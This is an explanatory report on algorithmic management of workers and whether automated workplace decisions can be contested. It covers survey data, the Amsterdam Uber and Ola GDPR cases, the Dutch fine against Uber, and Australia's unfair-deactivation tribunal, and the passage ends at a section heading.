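# Algorithmic management of workers as a test of whether AI decisions can be contested

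## What algorithmic management is and what contesting a decision requires

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or partly, what managers do: assign, monitor, evaluate, pay and discipline workers. The term first described ride-hailing and delivery platforms, where an app takes the place of a human supervisor. It now also covers ordinary employment. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, a set of policy proposals, mentions retail, warehouses and healthcare among the places where employers use it.

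Some of the resulting decisions are wrong because a phone records the wrong location, a customer lies, or a rule that makes sense on average gives the wrong result for a particular worker. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and get it changed when it is wrong. Recourse is the means a worker actually has to do this, inside the company or outside it, such as an appeal form, a union grievance or a lawsuit. A decision may be contestable in law while the worker has no effective recourse, because the appeal form only produces an automatic reply.

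### From assigning work to ending it

Assigning work is the oldest and least controversial function. BT Group, the British telecommunications company, built a program that matches its travelling repair staff to jobs. According to Adams-Prassl, the company designed the program with them and saved money, while leaving them a say in their schedules and room to handle unexpected problems on the job.

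Monitoring records what happens once work has started. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Scoring turns such records into a number or a rank. For example, a leaderboard may rank warehouse staff by items picked per hour. Pay can depend on the score, as when a program releases a bonus once a courier has completed sixty deliveries in a week. Sanctioning comes last. Software warns a worker who misses a quota (an output target per unit of time), or a platform deactivates the worker by suspending or closing the account, which ends access to work there.

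An error at one step in this chain affects the steps after it. If a courier's location is recorded wrongly, a delivery can be marked late, which lowers the courier's score. The courier may then lose a bonus or the account, and often sees only this last step.

Much algorithmic management uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. Suppose a delivery company suspends any courier who arrives late on more than one delivery in ten over a fortnight. A spreadsheet could apply that rule, although the estimated arrival times used to judge lateness may come from a trained model. The immediate effect on the courier is much the same either way. Adams-Prassl deliberately counts rule-based software as AI when employers manage people with it, and warns that some of these tools may fall outside the legal definition in the EU's AI Act.

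### How common it is

The widest comparison between countries is a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries. It asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers whether their firms had software for any of fifteen tasks, of which four involve instructing workers, seven monitoring them and four evaluating them. The first four rows below come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and the last from Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, an article on the same survey.

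| Firms with software that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| does any of the fifteen tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The top row overstates the similarities. The OECD counts a tool even if it only collects data on workers, so a firm with an electronic rota and a firm that times, ranks and disciplines its staff by software are both adopters. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, whereas Stan gives three to five as typical in Europe. The answers are also from the summer of 2024, and data in this field go out of date quickly.

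The bottom row has drawn the most attention. According to Stan's headline, US employers punish workers by software at sixteen times the European rate, but the survey only counted firms whose managers said they had a sanctioning tool. A firm that has used its tool once counts the same as one that issues a thousand warnings a week. The figures also don't show whether a person approved each sanction (the OECD's definition includes partial automation), whether the workers deserved it, or whether anyone appealed. They do show that a much larger share of firms have these tools in the US than in Europe. They are consistent with the OECD's own brief, which gives 14% for sanctioning tools across all countries, the simple average of 67, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1.

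The reason for the difference is less clear. Stan attributes it to law. The OECD's brief is more cautious, listing regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and workers' representatives as possible reasons for low adoption of such tools. Data from six countries at a single point in time can't show how much each factor contributes.

The European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer, a newer poll published on 14 October 2026, covers only small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies and does not separate AI from algorithmic management. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the companies use one or the other and a further 21% plan to. The most common use is customer service, at 47%, which need not involve managing workers. Performance monitoring stands at 36%. EUbusiness presents these two figures as shares of all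 companies interviewed, which cannot be right for customer service because only 42% of companies use the tools at all. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) treats them as shares of the companies that use the tools, which would mean that about 15% of all companies polled (36% of 42%) monitor performance this way.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Almost half said they do not trust automated systems in staff matters. This is some reassurance, but it is the employers' own account, and they could well count a manager who approves every recommendation without opening the file as a person making the decision.

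Surveys of workers give different numbers again. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19% of EU employees report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their hours. The monitoring figure, though narrowly defined, implies more than thirty million people. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compared several surveys and found estimates of 14.5% of firms in one, 42.3% of workers in another and 51.3% in a third. The OECD's shares are higher still because its definition is broader. The surveys also differ in their respondents and wording.

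### The employers' case

Software applies the same rule to every worker at once, while a human supervisor with forty staff forgets things, has favourites and is sometimes away. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full study behind the OECD's figures, lists consistency, objectivity and efficiency as potential benefits of the method. Of the managers who use the tools, 60% said the quality of their own decisions had improved, which they credited to better information and greater speed. They disagreed about bias, with US managers commonly thinking that the tools reduce it and European and Japanese managers more often seeing no effect or an increase.

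Platforms most need to act quickly in cases of fraud and customer safety. If a passenger reports an assault, or a driver turns out to have rented the account to a stranger, the platform cannot hold a hearing before it acts, because the next passenger may get into the car within minutes. Disclosure also has limits. Fraud checks lose much of their value once fraudsters know exactly how they work, and a complainant may have good reason to withhold their name from the worker they complained about. A recourse scheme that ignores these limits will not last. Eurofound notes that regulatory compliance can also drive algorithmic management in finance and transport.

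The most common concern among the managers the OECD surveyed, raised by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Nearly 90% reported at least one safeguard in their firm, but the OECD counts written guidelines and ethics officers as safeguards alongside complaint channels, so we cannot tell from this figure how many workers could appeal. About 63% of firms said they consult workers about the tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC), objects that most of those consultations are with managers.

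### What a working challenge needs

If the courier finds her account suspended, she needs notice that the company has made a decision and that software had a part in it. She needs reasons specific enough to answer, such as "late on 14 of 120 deliveries" rather than "breach of our guidelines". She also needs the evidence. Fourteen in 120 is 11.7%, above the limit of 10%. If the time stamps show that restaurants kept her waiting on five of the fourteen, her own rate is nine in 120, or 7.5%, and the suspension has no basis. Without the time stamps, she has only her word. In Europe she can try to get them through a data access request, a legal demand that a company hand over the personal data it holds on the person asking.

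The case then needs meaningful human review, which is review by a person who has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. A support agent who sees only "11.7%" on a screen, has three minutes per case and cannot reopen accounts has none of these. The review also needs a time limit, because few couriers can go months without income while an appeal is pending. Interim protection, a rule that keeps a worker in work or paid while a challenge is pending, reduces the harm of waiting. It is hardest to grant when the allegation is violence, though a company can pay a worker without yet letting them back on the road.

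If she wins, she needs a remedy, which means getting back her account and her lost earnings and having her record cleared. The company also has to correct the system. If its software keeps counting the restaurants' delays as hers, she will be over the limit again in two weeks, along with every other courier who collects from the same restaurants.

Current legislative proposals cover much of this list. Adams-Prassl proposes that employers tell workers which data and weightings a system uses, what competence and authority the people involved have, and how to ask for human review and contest the result, without overwhelming them with information. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, call for EU rules on independent human review and effective remedies, including a duty to suspend harmful systems.

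The underlying ideas are much older than the software, and lawyers know them as due process, which means notice and a hearing before someone who has not already decided. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, adapted them to automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the main scholarly statement of the "right to contest". American proposals at the time concentrated on governing systems in advance and as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argued that individuals should also have a right to challenge decisions, and pointed out that the EU already recognised one in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article covers solely automated decisions, meaning those with serious effects taken without meaningful human involvement. They also observed that lawmakers creating such a right may prescribe exact steps or set a general standard, and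 may grant only a procedure or also a substantive right on which the challenger can rely.

### The decision, the rule and the system

Our courier might object to any of three things. She might contest the single decision, arguing that she did not cause those five delays. She might contest the rule or threshold behind it, arguing that one in ten is too strict for a city centre in December, or that waiting time should never count. Or she might contest the use of the system at all, because she thinks that software should not end anyone's job, or that the company has no business tracking her location between deliveries.

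An individual appeal usually addresses only the decision, which helps the courier who appeals but leaves the threshold unchanged for everyone else. Aloisi and De Stefano stress that data protection law has the same gap, since an employer can comply with it fully and still impose unreasonable targets. They want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction of a system and its design. Employers can fairly reply that somebody must set the threshold and that setting it is part of running a business. Objections to the system itself mostly go to legislators. Examples include Adams-Prassl's proposal to prohibit automated termination in all circumstances, and bans on monitoring workers in private spaces.

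The outside bodies that hear challenges can also differ in what they review. Procedural review checks only whether the company followed the required steps, which here means giving the courier notice, stating its reasons and allowing her time to respond. If the company did all this, the suspension stands even if the time stamps were wrong. The suspension may be overturned if the company skipped a step, even if the courier was late every day. Merits review is a fresh judgment on whether the decision was justified, so the reviewer would look at the fourteen deliveries.

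Procedural review is cheaper, and it keeps judges out of decisions about how fast a courier should be. But a company can satisfy it with a form letter and a reviewer who never disagrees. Merits review can catch the error itself, but it takes longer and needs evidence that may be available only to the company. In a safety case, it may also need testimony from a reluctant complainant.

### Why work is a useful test, and where it may mislead

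Work is a good place to find out whether people can contest automated decisions in practice. Companies make so many of these decisions that errors show up as patterns, not just as isolated cases. The decisions affect workers' income, which gives workers a reason to contest them. Labour courts, unions and data protection authorities can already take up their complaints, whereas a loan applicant rejected by a scoring model has no union to turn to.

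Many workplace systems are simple, which limits what can be learned from them about contesting AI decisions. Anyone with the time stamps can recompute the courier's rate by hand, whereas a company that relies on a large model may not know the reason for a decision. If workers cannot get a mistaken decision reversed when the rule is a single threshold, the obstacle is access, authority or money, and a more complicated system is unlikely to remove it. But reversing decisions made by a simple rule would not show that the same procedure could handle a system whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

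The other complication is unequal bargaining power. A worker who depends on the company for next week's shifts may keep quiet about a decision that is plainly wrong, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that there were few errors. Human foremen also dismissed people unfairly before software did, and some workers who don't contest a decision made by software would not have contested a foreman's either.

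## The Uber and Ola drivers' cases in Amsterdam

Between 2020 and 2023, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola asked Dutch courts to make the companies explain decisions that software had made about them. Most of the drivers worked in Britain. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that gathers drivers' data on their behalf. The drivers based their claims on two articles of the GDPR.

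### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

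Article 15 lets people request access to their data whether or not a decision was automated. For automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Many lawyers call this a right to an explanation, but for years it was unclear what it covered. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam appeals, Metikoš (2023) recounts that some scholars took it to mean only a general description of the system, given in advance. Others replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

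Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person made the decision, the article does not apply, and on the Amsterdam courts' reading neither does the right to information about the logic. According to the official guidance, reprinted in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025), a token review does not count as human involvement. But telling a token review from a meaningful one takes evidence, which the company holds.

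### The first rulings, in 2021

The ADCU filed the deactivation case in October 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). It concerned three drivers from Britain and one from Lisbon. Uber had accused one of making irregular trips associated with fraud, and another of installing software to manipulate the driver app. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

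In two other cases, drivers for Uber and Ola wanted their data and an explanation of how the companies' systems worked, partly to prove that the companies controlled them closely enough to count as their employers.

The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases in March 2021. In the deactivation case, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that the drivers did not contest this account, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore concluded that people had made the decisions and that Uber did not have to explain the software, but it ordered Uber to give two of the drivers access to the data behind the accusations.

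In the data cases, the court held that the drivers had not shown a legal or significant effect from Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, or from Ola's trip assignment, earning profiles and detection of irregularities. It ruled differently on Ola's automated deductions from drivers' pay for rides classed as invalid, and ordered the company to disclose the main criteria for the deductions and the part those criteria played. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognised a right to this kind of information before. A deduction is the easiest of these effects to prove because it appears as a sum on a statement, whereas a driver has no record of the rides that went to someone else.

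A fourth ruling, in a separate case, became public on 14 April 2021. The same court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers within a week, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay up to €50,000, and to pay them just under €99,000 in total. These drivers won far more than any driver did in the March rulings. But the court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared at the hearing on 24 February, so nobody had tested the claim that its decisions were automated. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, Uber said it had not been properly notified of the case and would ask the court to set the judgment aside. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

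One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, lost his Uber account after the app detected sign-in attempts from two places and Uber accused him of sharing the account. A month later Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence, so he could not work for Uber's competitors either. He got the licence back through a London magistrates' court, which found that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised the regulator for accepting Uber's evidence so readily. Transport for London said that it always asks for the evidence and has to act immediately on identity fraud to protect passengers.

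### The deactivation appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of the March 2021 rulings. In the deactivation case, Uber described what sounds like meaningful human review. Software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules, then two members of the risk team made the decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

For three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown that human review of the decisions was meaningful. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The reviewers worked remotely from Kraków, and TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. According to WageIndicator's *April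 2023* summary of the deactivation ruling, Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated and Uber had breached Article 22.

Uber did not prove that the two people in Kraków had studied each file with care, though they may well have. The court did not rule out that reviewers who work in another country, or who start from a software flag, could be enough.

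The remaining driver lost. The driver did not dispute that Uber had held an interview before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview lets an accused driver answer the accusation, but it doesn't show that the accusation was right or how heavily the interviewer relied on the flag. Experiments on human reviewers are better evidence of how heavily they rely on flags. A company could take its decisions outside Article 22 by adding a ten-minute call, and the worker would then lose the right to information about the software.

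Uber also argued that the drivers were asking for trade secrets, which would help fraudsters and competitors. Dutch law allows a company to withhold information where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, but the court found that Uber's complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. For example, Uber might tell a driver that cancelled trips counted most and detours second, while withholding the exact number of cancellations that triggers a flag.

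The drivers had asked for information, and the appeal court's order gave them information they could use to dispute the fraud accusation elsewhere. The court did not decide whether they had committed fraud.

### Rides, prices, ratings and fraud scores

The two data appeals involved six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers. Employees clearly do not approve each ride offer, so the argument was again about how much these decisions affect drivers. This time the drivers won on most points. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the decisions that met the test for automated decision-making included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores". The companies therefore owed drivers information about the logic behind these decisions.

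Uber had a month to provide the personal data and faced a penalty if it did not. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Uber data case, PDF files were not good enough where the drivers had a right to machine-readable data. A driver who wants to check a year of fares against hours worked needs a file that a spreadsheet can open.

The companies had also argued that the drivers were abusing their access rights because they wanted the data for a dispute over employment status and for Worker Info Exchange's collection, not to check its accuracy. The court rejected this, as the district court had in 2021. People do not have to give a reason for an access request, and a second purpose does not make the request abusive. The opposite ruling would have made it much harder for workers to pool their data, which matters because one driver's record shows very little about how a company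 sets prices or distributes rides.

The court ruled against the drivers on one important point of law, holding that the right to information about the logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš finds this reading understandable, because the provision is badly drafted, but not compelling. The text grants the information "at least in those cases", which could mean that it is also due in some others. The Austrian data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a worker has no right to an explanation of a score that a manager read, considered and followed.

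### What the drivers obtained

On 5 October 2023, six months after the appeal in the deactivation case, the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the information it owed them. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had only supplied more detail about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. According to a copy of a TechCrunch report, *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), the company maintained that trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts.

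By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalties, because they gave Uber a reason to comply, and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an insight into its business. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court was satisfied with Uber's explanation of a third driver's removal.

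Three years after four drivers went to court in October 2020, only one had an explanation that a court considered sufficient. The appeal judgment alone had taken two and a half years, and Article 22 provides no interim protection. The drivers were able to continue because a union and a specialist organisation supported them. Any worker who brings a similar claim can now use the rulings on trade secrets, symbolic review and ride allocation, without another three years of argument over the same points.

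### Proving that a decision was automated

The 2021 deactivation ruling exposed a circular problem. A driver has a right to information about the software only if the decision was solely automated, but the records that would prove this are part of what the driver is asking for. The four drivers had never seen Uber's risk team at work. Under Dutch procedure they should have denied Uber's account of it, but they had no evidence to contradict it.

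The appeal court reduced the problem by requiring Uber to show what its staff had done in these particular cases. Once the drivers disputed the human review, a general description of it was no longer enough. This fits the GDPR, which requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. But the outcome then depends on how much detail a court demands, and a less demanding judge may accept a short note of each review or a record of one phone call.

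Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice, both on credit scoring, have since changed the legal position. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated how likely people were to meet their payment obligations, and lenders used the scores. The agency could say that it had only produced a number, and the lender that a person had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Uber's fraud flag could count as the decision if the Kraków team nearly always followed it. But this would extend a ruling about two separate companies to two departments of one company. The worker would also have to show how strongly the team relied on the flag, and only Uber knows the best evidence of this, the share of flags that staff overturned. Adams-Prassl thinks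 the judgment has added to the confusion over what Article 22 covers.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. This protects the person more than a flat refusal would, and is safer for the company than full disclosure to someone it suspects of fraud. The ruling still helps only people who can show that the decision was automated.

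A regulator can demand a company's internal records, which makes the problem much smaller. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case and fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and when it permanently removed drivers over ratings. The violations date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has stopped them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

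Uber has appealed. It says that the suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The number of drivers removed is relevant to whether the fine is too high, but not to whether those decisions were lawful. The fine may be overturned, since an analysis cited by PPC Land (2026) found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value. The published findings on fraud also concern temporary blocks, so they do not settle whether Uber's staff properly reviewed permanent removals, which was the question in the Amsterdam appeal.

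This route took six years, twice as long as the lawsuit, and a fine does not compensate drivers for lost earnings. A Swiss group that had helped the French drivers is preparing a compensation claim. Worker Info Exchange's international foundation has also begun a collective action in Amsterdam over automated pay and ride allocation.

Adams-Prassl questions whether a general ban on automated decisions makes sense, because national authorities and courts apply it inconsistently and involving a human can make some decisions worse. He would prefer specific rules, such as his proposed ban on automated dismissal, with other safeguards for other decisions. Such rules would settle which decisions need a human, but someone would still have to check whether the human had really made them.

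### The digital omnibus

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions resemble today's exceptions, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

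A driver can currently argue that Uber did not need to automate a suspension because its risk team could have handled it. The Commission's proposed wording would remove that argument, and PPC Land comments that the analysis behind the Uber fine would have looked different under it. The safeguards would remain, so a driver could still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but only after the software had closed the account. Platforms would gain legal certainty and could block a suspected fraudster at once.

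The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber and Ola made much the same argument in Amsterdam and lost. In netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors conclude that the package would weaken workers' data rights.

These changes are not yet law, and the existing Article 22 applies until they take effect. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It must now negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

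## Australia's tribunal for unfair deactivation

Since 26 February 2025, workers in Australia who lose access to a platform have been able to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to decide whether the deactivation was unfair. If it was, the Commission can order the platform to take them back. Before this change, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Australia had no consistent national rules on ending these workers' contracts. Workers can apply regardless of how much of the deactivation was automated, whereas the drivers in Amsterdam had a right to an explanation of the software only if it alone had made the decision.

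### Who can apply

The scheme protects "employee-like" workers. *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a Fair Work Commission ruling on an Uber driver, sets out the definition. It covers contractors who personally do all or most of the work they take on through a digital platform and who meet at least two of three conditions: they have little bargaining power over their contract, they are paid no more than employees doing comparable work, and they have little authority over how they do the work.

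Workers must also have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months, and they normally have 21 days to apply. The Fair Work Commission (2025) put the income ceiling for applicants at A$183,100 from July 2025.

The six-month rule can be harsh on new workers. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), one of a series of anonymised case summaries, describes a driver who joined Uber on 8 November 2025 and lost the account on 3 May 2026. The Commission dismissed the claim because the driver was five days short of six months. Established drivers have more leeway. Ravi Bhadaliya, who had driven since 2020, took almost nine weeks off and was still protected, according to *Uber loses battle over driver's nine-week overseas break* in the trade magazine HRD.

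### The Code, its exceptions and the remedies

The Australian Government wrote the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code after talks with unions and with platforms including Uber, Menulog and DoorDash. Before deactivating a worker, a platform must have a valid reason and give a warning, as the law firm HR Legal (2025) explains. If the problem continues, the platform sends a preliminary deactivation notice with enough information for the worker to respond. It then considers the response, makes any inquiries and tells the worker the outcome. The code also has sections on time limits, representation, record keeping and the worker's data after reinstatement.

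A worker wins only if the deactivation was both unfair and inconsistent with the Code. A platform that followed the Code has a complete defence, even if the Commission would have decided differently. If the worker shows that the platform departed from the Code, the Commission conducts a merits review. It looks at whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, whether it followed the relevant steps, and anything else the Commission considers relevant.

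There are two exceptions for urgent cases. A platform may suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it reasonably believes that this is necessary for someone's safety, that the worker has committed fraud, or that the worker lacks a required licence. It may use the time to investigate or to refer the matter to the police. The second exception is that a deactivation because of serious misconduct is not unfair, and ABLIS's *Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code*, a government page for businesses, confirms that the Code does not apply. Permanent removal without following the Code seems to require that the misconduct really happened, whereas reasonable belief is enough for a short suspension.

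The main remedy is reactivation, which means restoring the worker to the position they would have been in without the deactivation. The Commission can also order the platform to make up lost pay, taking into account what the worker earned elsewhere, but only if it orders reactivation. It cannot award any other compensation.

### Umair Ayyub's ratings

Umair Ayyub, a delivery driver in Canberra, had completed more than 18,000 passenger trips for Uber and 5,856 deliveries for Uber Eats, with no recorded complaint about a defective order. Uber Eats deactivated him on 8 July 2025 because his approval rating was below 85%. A Commission member upheld the decision. On 10 April 2026 a Full Bench, a three-member appeal panel, overturned that ruling and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

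Customers and merchants could give each delivery a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. Ayyub had 20 negative ratings in his last 100 rated trips before his preliminary notice, nine of them without a reason. One merchant had written "no delivery bag", but Ayyub testified that he always used one, and Uber Eats did not dispute this.

The Transport Workers' Union (TWU), which supported Ayyub, counts far fewer negatives: nine in more than 700 deliveries (TWU (2026)). The union may be counting a shorter period. If customers rated 7.2% of 700 deliveries, Ayyub received about 50 ratings, and nine negatives would give him a score of 82%, still below the threshold. The union's figure makes the rating system look more absurd than it was, because most of the 700 customers left no rating.

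Software handled everything up to and including the preliminary notice. The Full Bench found that "no human is involved in any decision-making in respect of the process". A team in the Philippines or India then assessed Ayyub's response, but it could consider only five prescribed matters. He had explained that parking in Canberra is difficult, that traffic held him up and that apartment buildings are awkward to deliver to. None of these explanations fell within the five matters, so the reviewers could not take them into account even if they believed him.

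According to HRD, the bench held that the Code requires the platform to weigh up each case, and that this judgment "would need to be made by a human actor". In Europe, human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, whereas the Australian Code requires the platform to have a person make that judgment, and the Commission can examine whether it has complied.

Uber Eats had also applied the threshold unfairly. It introduced the 85% minimum in late 2024, told Ayyub about it on 21 February 2025, and then counted some ratings from before that date. It never told drivers that it used both a running score from the date of the first notification and a separate score for the last ten rated trips. After his final warning, Ayyub's rating was 85.7%, but his earlier ratings kept the running score below the minimum. Six approvals in seven ratings, or twelve in fourteen, would give 85.7%, so his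 improvement may have come from very few customers' ratings.

The bench also found two smaller breaches. The warnings told Ayyub that he could get help from a person but did not mention a union representative. Uber Eats then took five weeks to tell him about its 3 June decision to remove him, although its software had acted quickly at every earlier stage.

The ruling does not ban rating thresholds, and Uber Eats could probably keep its 85% minimum if it explained the method to drivers in advance and let reviewers consider the drivers' explanations. Two earlier Commission decisions had found the same threshold reasonable. The workers in those cases had represented themselves, while Ayyub had the union and a barrister, who raised points that nobody had argued before. A worker's chance of exposing a faulty rule may therefore depend heavily on who represents them.

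### How much ten ratings can show

A platform needs some way to find couriers who do bad work, and customers notice things its software does not record. But a score from ten ratings depends a lot on luck. It moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a courier needs 90% to meet a minimum of 85%, which allows only one negative rating.

This illustrative calculation was not part of the Ayyub case. Suppose that 88% of a courier's customers are satisfied, that those who leave ratings are typical, and that each rating is independent of the others. The chance of no negative ratings in ten is 0.88¹⁰, or 27.9%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.12 × 0.88⁹, or 38.0%. That leaves a 34.2% chance of two or more, so a courier who is above the standard fails about one time in three.

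| Courier's true approval rate | Chance of falling below 85% on ten ratings |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 88% | 34% |
| 85% | 46% |
| 80% | 62% |

The test can also wrongly pass a courier whom the platform has some reason to remove. A courier with a true rate of 80% passes 38% of the time.

Basing the score on 100 ratings would cut the 88% courier's risk of falling below the minimum to about 14%. But if only 7.2% of deliveries receive a rating, collecting 100 ratings takes roughly 1,400 deliveries, and a bad courier could stay on the platform all that time. Uber Eats also used a running score, which would usually have been steadier than the last ten ratings, but drivers apparently had to pass both tests.

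The assumption that raters are typical also favors the platform, since annoyed customers may be more likely to rate. If they are twice as likely, a courier who disappoints only 6.4% of customers will appear to disappoint 12%. Human review helps here only if the reviewer can ask why the ratings were negative and knows how few there are.

### Ending a case by reactivating the driver

Mohammad Shareef Hotak picked up three passengers in Adelaide on the night of 24 March 2025. One of them reported that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak said he had asked them to stop using drugs in his car and to leave, and that they then assaulted him from behind. He called the emergency number and made a police report. Uber deactivated him on 8 April.

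Uber restored Hotak's account on 19 May, just before it had to file its response at the Commission. It accepted that it could not show the deactivation had been fair or had followed the Code, but argued that the case was over because the Act defines a deactivated worker as someone who "is no longer able" to work, and Hotak was driving again. It said there was nothing left to reactivate, and that the Commission could not award lost pay without a reactivation order. Uber added that the Commission could still order it to pay costs if it reactivated a driver unreasonably late.

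Hotak's lawyers replied that under this reading a platform could wait until the hearing was over, see that it was likely to lose, and reactivate the driver to avoid paying anything. They also pointed to the exception for suspensions of up to seven business days, which would have little purpose if restoring the account ended every claim. Because Hotak had been away for over a month, he might have to work regularly for another six months before the law protected him from another deactivation.

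On 23 September 2025 a Full Bench ordered Hotak's reactivation even though he was already back at work, and told the parties to work out his lost pay. According to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' statement *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case*, the Bench warned that tactical reinstatement would let platforms avoid accountability.

Uber still reactivates drivers during proceedings, but it has changed how it does so. In a later case, the Fair Work Commission recorded that Uber had restored a driver's account on 20 February 2026 after 67 days, on the same terms as before, and had agreed to treat the driver's service as unbroken. Hotak had asked for both. The driver in the later case had averaged A$504.87 a week through Uber, so the lost income would be about A$4,800, less anything earned elsewhere. This is a lot for the driver but probably less than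 the cost of a contested hearing, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

### Complaints of misconduct

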